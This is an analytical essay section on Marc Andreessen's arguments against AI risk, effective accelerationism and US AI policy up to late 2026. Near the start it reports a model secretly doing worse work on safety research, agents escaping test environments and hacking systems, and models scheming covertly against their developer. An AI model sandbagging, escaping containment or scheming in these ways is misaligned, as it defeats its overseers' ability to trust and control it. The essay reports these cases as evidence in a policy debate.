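Andreessen also calls the fear of extinction unscientific. He asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know they were "getting into a danger zone". These are fair questions, especially the last. Yudkowsky did not base his near-certainty that everyone would die on an experiment.

Researchers cannot directly test whether AI would cause human extinction. They cannot directly test the effects of all-out nuclear war either, yet people reasonably fear it. They can test the smaller claims that the extinction prediction depends on: that trained systems sometimes pursue ends their developers did not intend, that they sometimes conceal it, and that they can get past barriers. Andreessen's claim that AI "will not destroy the world" is no easier to test, and it covers every AI system anyone will ever build.

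There was little evidence either way in 2023, but there is more now. OpenAI reported in November 2026, in "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks", that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that this was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Reuters reported in December that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed cases of AI agents getting out of test environments and hacking other systems. The technology newsletter Platformer cited revelations that OpenAI models had schemed against the company for months on secret message boards, and concluded that whether people can control AI systems is "no longer a theoretical question".

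These cases make "it doesn't have goals" very hard to defend in the sense that matters for safety. Whether or not they felt anything, these systems acted towards results that their developers did not want, and in some cases hid it. GPT-6 Astra resembles the machine Andreessen described to Harris, which was intelligent enough to question its instructions, but it questioned them by quietly doing bad work, which is unusual behavior for a tool.

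This evidence supports the premise that AI systems can work against their developers, but it gives little support to the premise that such a system would win, and it doesn't show that AI will cause human extinction. Escaping a test environment is much easier for an agent than surviving while companies and governments try to shut it down, and in these cases the companies found out and disclosed it. Doing poor safety research because of moral objections isn't a step towards murder either. OpenAI thought that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, so the model's dishonesty was a bigger problem than its values.

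Mass use of AI without catastrophe supports Andreessen's case for deployment. OpenAI alone said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. This is strong evidence against the view that ordinary chatbots would be deadly, but much weaker evidence about frontier development. The warnings concern systems capable enough to resist correction, and the years before such systems exist would look uneventful whether or not the warnings were right.

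Andreessen could fairly object that no amount of safe use would then count as evidence against the fear. People who hold it should answer him by saying in advance which AI abilities, used for how long without serious trouble, would change their minds.

In a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he made a better argument, that utopians and doomers both overestimate how quickly a messy world of eight billion people can change. Unlike his earlier comparison of AI to a toaster, this argument is consistent with what AI agents have done recently, and events could prove it wrong. But it is a reason to expect more time, which mainly helps people who would use it to make AI safer. It also fits badly with the "absolutely stratospheric" productivity growth he imagined in 2023 if machines took over all existing work.

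### Panics about earlier technologies

Andreessen explains the widespread worry about AI by saying that every important new technology, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic. He recommends Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old newspaper scares. His argument has some value as a rule of thumb, since someone who knew nothing about AI except that newspapers were printing alarming stories about it should discount the alarm a good deal.

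Jacobs asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted harm from a new technology and, if so, where they were in the archive. Public health researchers did so in the 1920s, when they warned that leaded petrol would poison the population. A collection that includes only failed warnings can't be used to estimate how often such warnings are wrong.

Slow Boring's *The Techno-Optimist's Fallacy* identified the underlying mistake in Andreessen's later manifesto: technological progress has been enormously good for people on the whole, but it doesn't follow that each new technology is good. The same point applies to his call to drive AI into the economy.

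The worry about AI is also unusual because some of the most eminent people in the field share it. To explain why those still building AI would voice it, Andreessen quotes John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." On this view, an AI executive who warns of extinction is boasting about how powerful his product is. That may well be true of some executives, but it is a poor explanation for the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the dangers.

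Andreessen is right that it looks odd to build something you think might kill everyone, but vanity is only one possible reason for doing so. Several heads of AI labs have said that someone will build it anyway, and that they would rather a careful company did. They may be fooling themselves, but their reasoning is much like Andreessen's own about China.

### "Paid to be doomers"

Andreessen's theory of Baptists and bootleggers is more useful as advice about lawmaking than as an argument about danger. The Baptists are sincere reformers, and the bootleggers are profiteers who hide behind them. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but those banks ended up larger than before. Anyone drafting a law on AI should ask which companies it would protect. But alcohol did ruin lives, even though bootleggers grew rich from Prohibition.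 Andreessen himself says that sincere reformers can be right and still serve as cover.

Andreessen also says that professional safety researchers and ethicists are "paid to be doomers". Jacobs followed one of the links that Andreessen offered as evidence that universities pay people to attack AI. It led to a Stanford project whose researchers had studied both benefits and dangers, and had found many benefits and some causes for concern. Jacobs called Andreessen's description "a plain old lie". Salaries can bias people, but nearly all experts on any danger are paid for their work, including oncologists, whom few patients distrust for that reason.

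The same test also raises doubts about a16z. In a 2023 profile of Andreessen, TIME reported that the firm had backed 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least ten more in 2023, and had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in AI. Its investments included OpenAI and Character.AI, a maker of chatbot companions. Jacobs found it deeply ironic that Andreessen questions the motives of people supposedly paid to attack AI, when "the more AI succeeds the more *he* gets paid". The conflict of interest matters more now that he is advising the President.

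Andreessen is open about his stake in AI. He ends the essay by saying how thrilled he and his firm are to back AI engineers. That stake does not make him wrong. Janz also invests in AI startups, and he came to the opposite conclusion about the risk.

### The cult and the airstrikes

Andreessen's harshest charge is that "AI risk" has become an apocalypse cult. He mentions the Manson Family and Heaven's Gate, then quotes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming transformation of the world, inserting details of AI risk in square brackets. The comparison has some basis, since the movement grew up largely around the San Francisco Bay Area, with its own vocabulary and a prophecy of doom. Andreessen also links to a first-hand account of life around two of its organisations.

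But by that definition his own essay is nearly as millenarian. He too foresees AI transforming society and describes "a straight spiral up to a material utopia". Millenarians also usually expect a reward at the end, whereas Yudkowsky expected to die along with everyone else. Executives at rival companies and academics with no connection to the Bay Area scene also signed the extinction statement of May 2023.

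As evidence that the cult is dangerous, Andreessen says its members are "already calling for physical violence", including airstrikes on data centres and nuclear war. Yudkowsky did propose airstrikes in his TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, where he wrote that governments should "be less scared of a shooting conflict between nations" than of a country breaking the moratorium. He accepted the risk of nuclear war but did not call for one.

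Like Andreessen, Vice missed the difference. Its article *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that Yudkowsky wanted the world to threaten nuclear strikes on countries that continued their AI research. Yudkowsky had partly invited this misreading by ranking the prevention of extinction by AI above the prevention of a full nuclear exchange.

His proposal is still extreme, and a reader who thinks the risk from AI is small should find it appalling. But he was asking governments to enforce an international agreement, which is very different from urging followers to attack anyone. He was also an outlier. Neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement mentioned airstrikes, and Jacobs objected that Andreessen had treated just about the most extreme critic of AI as typical.

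The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found Andreessen's arguments "bizarrely poor" for so intelligent a man, and looked for a charitable explanation in *The Dial of Progress* (2023). He suggested that Andreessen thinks the public can't handle nuance and that society has in effect a single dial, which turns all technological progress up or down. On that view, any talk of extinction holds back housing and energy along with AI, so the right thing to do is to cheer for progress by whatever means work. Mowshowitz would himself turn such a dial all the way up, but he objected to judging arguments by which side they help when the question is how to avoid extinction.

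This is a guess about motives, much like Andreessen's guesses about the doomers. Andreessen gave Aarthi and Sriram a simpler account of how he came to write the essay. He said he waits until he is so frustrated that his head is about to explode.

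## How the call entered accelerationism and US policy

When Andreessen wrote his essay, an online movement already wanted AI to advance as fast as possible. He publicly joined it within months, and his firm later spent heavily on American AI policy. Many of his ideas are now common in Washington, though it is hard to tell how many of them spread there because of him.

### Effective accelerationism

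Accelerationism is the view that people should speed up technological progress, especially in AI, rather than restrain it. The term predates the current debate about AI. Its best-known theorist is the British philosopher Nick Land, who in the 1990s described capitalism and technology as a single process running beyond human control, and welcomed it.

*Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, traces the online version to May 2022, when a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. The name is a play on effective altruism, a movement whose donors have paid for much of the research on AI risk. That July, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), also a pseudonym, gave the movement a theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Forbes later identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

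They start from the claim that matter with a supply of energy tends to arrange itself to capture more energy and use it up faster. They present life, intelligence and capitalism as successive products of this tendency. In their view, markets steer resources towards whatever helps civilisation grow, while governments have too little information to steer anything so complex. They conclude that people should help the process along instead of trying to control it, which they call following the "will of the universe".

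The physics doesn't support that conclusion, because even if the universe favours a certain future, people have no duty to bring it about. One reader told a story in the comments under the post about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body will return useful nitrogen to the ecosystem.

Their argument about variety is better. They cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster the more its members differ in fitness. By analogy, a society that allows many competing experiments should improve faster than one that follows a single plan. This is a respectable case for startups and against central planning. But natural selection favors whatever copies itself, whether or not people value it, and it works only if the population survives its failures.

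*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) lists Beff Jezos and bayeslord first among its "patron saints". A month later, on the weekend after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Andreessen posted "E/acc!", short for effective accelerationism, according to Fortune (2023). In 2025 he was still discussing the movement's roots in thermodynamics, on a podcast with Ellis.

Andreessen and the founders disagree about what AI is, though. Beff Jezos and bayeslord have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and expect conscious machines to carry intelligence to the stars. Andreessen's main reason for not fearing AI is that it is code that people will always control, and that reason is wrong if the founders are right.

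### What the manifesto added

The manifesto, published on 16 October 2023, extended the June essay's argument from AI to technology in general. Andreessen wants a thousandfold increase in energy use and thinks the world could easily hold 50 billion people. He says he believes in accelerationism, which he defines as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He warns that technologically weak democracies lose to autocratic rivals, but does not name China, which was prominent in the essay.

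Andreessen also argues that any deceleration of AI "will cost lives", and that deaths AI could have prevented, had nobody stopped it from existing, are "a form of murder". The argument is strong when applied to deployment. If a hospital could use an existing system to catch cancers that its doctors miss, patients die during each year of delay, though nobody can identify them. But haste can kill people too, and anyone who counts deaths from delay has to count those as well. Andreessen's examples of preventable deaths include car crashes and friendly fire, and engineers could keep working to prevent both during a pause on training larger language models.

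The manifesto adds an argument about jobs that wasn't in the essay. Andreessen invokes comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because an hour spent typing is an hour not spent operating. Andreessen concludes that a free market guarantees high employment at any level of technology. But an AI, unlike the surgeon, can be copied. If a company can rent another copy for less than a person needs to live on, comparative advantage gives it no reason to pay the person more. The argument works better while chips are scarce, since companies would then save their AI for the tasks where it helps most.

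Accelerationism goes well beyond ordinary optimism about technology. The manifesto's list of ideas to oppose includes "existential risk", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and even "risk management". An ordinary optimist believes that technology has mostly made life better but can still want crash tests for cars, and many of the people warning about AI are optimists in this sense.

In his November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, agreed with Andreessen about most technology but thought AI was different because it could become a new kind of mind that surpasses our own. He proposed d/acc, in which the "d" stands mainly for defence, but also for decentralisation and democracy. Its supporters would speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software. Early in 2025,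 Buterin also discussed hardware controls that could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

The e/acc founders leave the direction of progress to markets, whereas Buterin wants people to choose it. Choosing is difficult when the same technology helps both attackers and defenders, as models that find software flaws do. Andreessen had called for major efforts on defence in his June 2023 essay, so he was closer to d/acc then than in October.

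### Whether the sentence became a slogan

There is little evidence that Andreessen's phrase "as fast and hard as we possibly can" became a rallying cry. CNBC quoted the sentence in June 2023, and Slashdot's *Marc Andreessen Criticizes 'AI Doomers'* repeated it to an audience of programmers. Both presented it as a way to head off Chinese influence, a link that Andreessen's wording leaves open. Slashdot's headline was also about China.

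After that month the sentence is hard to find, and no documented use by an accelerationist is known. This is weak evidence that accelerationists didn't use it, since much of e/acc happened in social media posts and live audio chats that are hard to search. But Andreessen himself did not repeat it in the manifesto. His closest wording there was that people should expand intelligence "as fully and broadly as we possibly can".

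Two of Andreessen's other lines got more attention. Transformer was still quoting his claim about the "single greatest risk" in 2026, as a typical statement of the case for racing China. Within a day or so of the manifesto's publication, Axios quoted the line about murder, and 404 Media ran a headline that paraphrased it, naturally enough, as Andreessen calling AI regulation a form of murder.

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) had its own slogans before Andreessen wrote about it. Know Your Meme preserves a post from 1 June 2022 in which Beff Jezos, whose user name already ended in "e/acc", told readers to "help unleash the beast, or get out of the way". According to the record at openparliament.ca, a Canadian member of parliament complained in committee about the "mantra" of effective accelerationism, which the member attributed to Andreessen and the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Andreessen's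 call to drive AI into the economy "as fast and hard as we possibly can" summarizes what he wanted well, but people who repeated his views mostly used other words.

### One dial, or many

Mowshowitz's objection to treating all progress as a single thing to speed up or slow down applies to the whole accelerationist position. He himself wants far more building and far less regulation in most of the economy, but also thinks AI might kill everyone. These views are consistent, because the reasons for letting people build flats have no bearing on whether anyone can control a superhuman machine.

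An accelerationist could reply that the fears are connected politically even if they aren't logically. Andreessen's example is nuclear power, which he thinks excessive caution stifled. A newer example is the vote of November 2026, when voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, largely over electricity bills, water and pollution. Data centres run medical software as well as frontier models, so public anger about one part of AI can hold back all of it. But that is a reason to keep the arguments apart, and the manifesto merges them by listing "existential risk" and "sustainability" as names for one campaign.

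In Slow Boring, Matthew Yglesias described the techno-optimist's fallacy, which is to assume that the benefits of technology as a whole justify each new technology. An accelerationist might answer that nobody can reliably identify the bad ones in advance, so allowing everything could work better than having officials judge case by case and overlook the benefits they prevent. Many of Andreessen's critics could fairly reply that they find this persuasive for most inventions, because people can discover the harm and withdraw the product. But people can't do that after a mistake they don't survive, and the good record of allowing everything includes only mistakes that people survived.

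### From Schumer's forum to the AI Action Plan

Andreessen was already talking to policymakers in the summer of 2023. *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’* (Mollman, 2023) reported his remark that those conversations changed once someone raised China. In October, eight days after the manifesto, he took part in one of the AI forums held by Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, and submitted a written statement.

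This shows access but not necessarily influence. Schumer's group published a road map in May 2024 that called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-military AI research, but it took that figure from the National Security Commission on AI's 2021 report. The race with China was also already a familiar argument in Washington. Mark Zuckerberg had used it in the Senate in 2018 to oppose restrictions on facial recognition, according to Transformer.

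The clearest case of lobbying came in 2024, over California's SB 1047, which would have made developers of the most expensive models test them for safety before release. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI" and urged Californians to contact their legislators.

The legislature passed the bill anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. His objection resembles Andreessen's view that the law should regulate how AI is used rather than how it is built, but many others had made the same point, and OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Their opposition fits poorly with Andreessen's theory of bootleggers, under which big companies should have welcomed a costly rule that might burden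 their smaller rivals.

Sriram Krishnan is a more direct connection. A former general partner at Andreessen Horowitz and a host of the Aarthi and Sriram podcast, he became a White House adviser on AI under President Trump. He has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Officials who think this way believe the United States wins by getting the world to use American AI, and that being first to some decisive invention matters less. They treat deployment as the way to win the race, whereas Andreessen had called for it "in the process" of winning.

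The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. It proposes fewer regulatory barriers, faster construction of data centres, more use of AI by government and a "try-first" culture across American industry. The call for a "try-first" culture is probably the closest federal policy comes to driving AI into the economy as fast as possible. The plan also promotes open models, as the essay did. But it includes research on controlling and interpreting AI systems, and government testing of frontier models for national security risks, neither of which Andreessen had asked for.

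The plan and the statements below closely resemble Andreessen's essay, and a former partner of his firm was in the White House, but none of this shows that officials took their ideas from the essay. In *The State of American AI Policy*, an a16z podcast, Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025) celebrated the shift from "pause AI" to "win the AI race", and their summary gives China's rapid progress as one cause. Other groups were using the same language. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, had urged "accelerating the development and diffusion of AI technologies" without unnecessary regulation. In a speech reprinted by World Commerce Review, Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that the future of AI would "not be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building.

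Nonzero's *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?* said that accelerationists controlled Washington's AI policy. It cited an order Trump was considering against states that regulate AI, and he signed such an order in December 2025. But overriding the states by law had little support in the Senate, which voted 99 to 1 in July of that year to remove a ban on state AI rules from a budget bill.

### The elections of 2026

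Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, is a network of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Andreessen and Horowitz gave it $25 million each, so Andreessen's influence here is documented. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, summarises the network's beliefs: AI means abundance, regulation protects incumbents and helps China, and one federal law should override the states. The first two closely match the 2023 essay.

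The network's largest fight was in a Democratic primary in New York in June. It spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network spent about $10 million in November, mostly on safe seats. The only competitive race in which it spent heavily was Republican Darline Graham's run for the Senate, which it supported with $4.8 million. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

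These results were poor, but they don't clearly show that voters rejected accelerationism. Democrats won almost everywhere, including in states where they seldom win, and Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but they may still have voted for their usual party. Pro-industry groups also spent less, $27.9 million by Gage's count, compared with $44.4 million from groups that favour stricter rules.

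White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) gives a much larger figure for the industry's losses, but about $170 million of that money came from crypto groups, whose biggest defeat was in Ohio. It found that crypto and AI groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* reported that technology money in California mostly backed winners, but largely by supporting Democrats in safe districts.

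The losses matter most for their effect on Congress. Lawmakers who feared a well-funded opponent now have less reason to. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 that would mandate testing and require the most powerful models to be approved before release, though it would still need Trump's signature.

### The White House accord

Trump had already moved somewhat away from the hands-off approach. On 29 September 2026 he signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 30 September 2026). In December the White House announced that the companies would hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

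Andreessen could accept much of this, because the accord does not bind startups or people who release open models and does not limit how fast anyone deploys AI. He might worry that Congress will later turn it into a law whose audits only large companies can afford. People who fear frontier development object that companies are choosing and paying their own inspectors under an agreement with no legal force. How much the auditors will check depends partly on the control standards, which the companies are due to settle in January, along with dates for board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).
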